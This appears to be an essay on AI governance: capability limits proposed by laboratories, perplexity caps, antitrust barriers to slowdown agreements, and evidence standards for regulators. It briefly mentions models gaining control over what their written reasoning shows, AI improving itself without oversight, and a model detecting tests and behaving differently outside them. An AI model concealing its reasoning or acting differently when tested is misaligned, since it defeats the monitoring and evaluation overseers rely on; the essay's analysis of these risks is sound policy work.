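In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If laboratories applied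 that test seriously, designs that are easy to monitor would have an advantage that the market doesn't currently give them.

OpenAI argues that laboratories need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

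These statements suggest that developers choose capability partly because they expect their rivals to. What an agreement on limits would need depends on what a company would do if all its rivals stopped. A company that would rather stop too only needs a reliable way to see what its rivals are doing, but if it would rather race ahead, the agreement also needs a penalty large enough to deter it. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's public statements can't settle which kind of company it is, since either kind would say it wanted limits.

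Companies have begun to share measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores, which show how well its models predict text, and acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. He agreed that laboratories must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

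A limit on perplexity might slow the growth of unwritten reasoning, but more reinforcement learning could give models greater control over what their written reasoning shows, which would complicate safety by design.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much such a limit would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If this carries over to the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

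If the frontier slowed to 52% of its old speed and a safe project 14 months behind kept its own speed, the project would catch up in about 29 months, twice as long as under a complete halt. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, it could take 22 to 56 months. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore help designs that are already close much more than designs that are far behind.

### The antitrust obstacle

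Agreements between competitors to slow AI development may be illegal. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to coordinate on slowing development. He wrote that the US government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

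Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that a slowdown reduces the value of what they pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and uses no leaked documents, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's answer as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want three times their losses and an order to stop.

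An agreement between companies to slow AI may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court held that the society could not justify restricting competition by saying that competition itself was unsafe. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI. One expert cited the 1978 case as a reason to doubt that courts or agencies may weigh safety against competition at all.

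Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption. Several recommended that companies ask the authorities for a view on a specific plan before carrying it out, and one suggested working through a standards organisation. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Sharing test methods is probably much safer legally than agreeing not to release better models before a set date.

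An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. Senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the administration has dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). His suspicion is reasonable, since a limit that only today's leaders can meet would also protect their profits.

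A legal limit largely avoids the problem, because companies that obey a regulator have not made a private agreement. This is a strong practical reason to prefer something like the SAFE draft to a voluntary pact. But such a law would bind only companies within the regulator's jurisdiction, and Ammann has already judged that timely international agreement on AI gatekeepers is less likely than ARIA once hoped.

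### Bad rules, paperwork and testing

Rules that require a particular design can also preserve the wrong one. If a law in 2013 had required decision trees or Bayesian networks for important decisions, as the transparency arguments of the time might have suggested, it would now exclude better systems, and perhaps some safer ones. Rules about outcomes avoid this problem, but they require a way to measure the outcome. Nobody has one for the worst AI risks, so regulators tend to ask companies for documents about how they work instead.

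A product can be dangerous even when its safety documents are in order. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. It worked as specified, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had underestimated the danger of a false reading, and tracing the code to its requirements could not reveal that the requirements were bad. An AI company could similarly produce a complete set of risk assessments for a system that nobody understands, and a large company can afford the paperwork more easily than a small team with a better design.

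A stronger objection from defenders of end-to-end learning is that their systems can meet any reasonable standard through testing alone. This may well be true for driving. If a fleet drives 135 million miles without a fatal crash, its owner can be about 95% confident that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. That distance is three times the average between human drivers' fatal crashes in the IIHS data. A fleet driving four million miles a week would cover it in about eight months. A regulator who sees such a record has little reason to care whether the driving software is divided into modules.

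Aviation authorities expect failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night, so authorities also want evidence about how a system works.

AI catastrophes are closer to the aircraft case, but even harder to test for. Nobody can run a trial that might end in losing control of the system, and a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. A regulator who accepted only test results would give a design no credit for having a proof or a verified backup. Requiring better evidence would favour such designs where they exist. But no developer can yet supply that evidence for a general-purpose assistant, so the requirement would keep every such assistant off the market, including safe ones,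 until somebody could.
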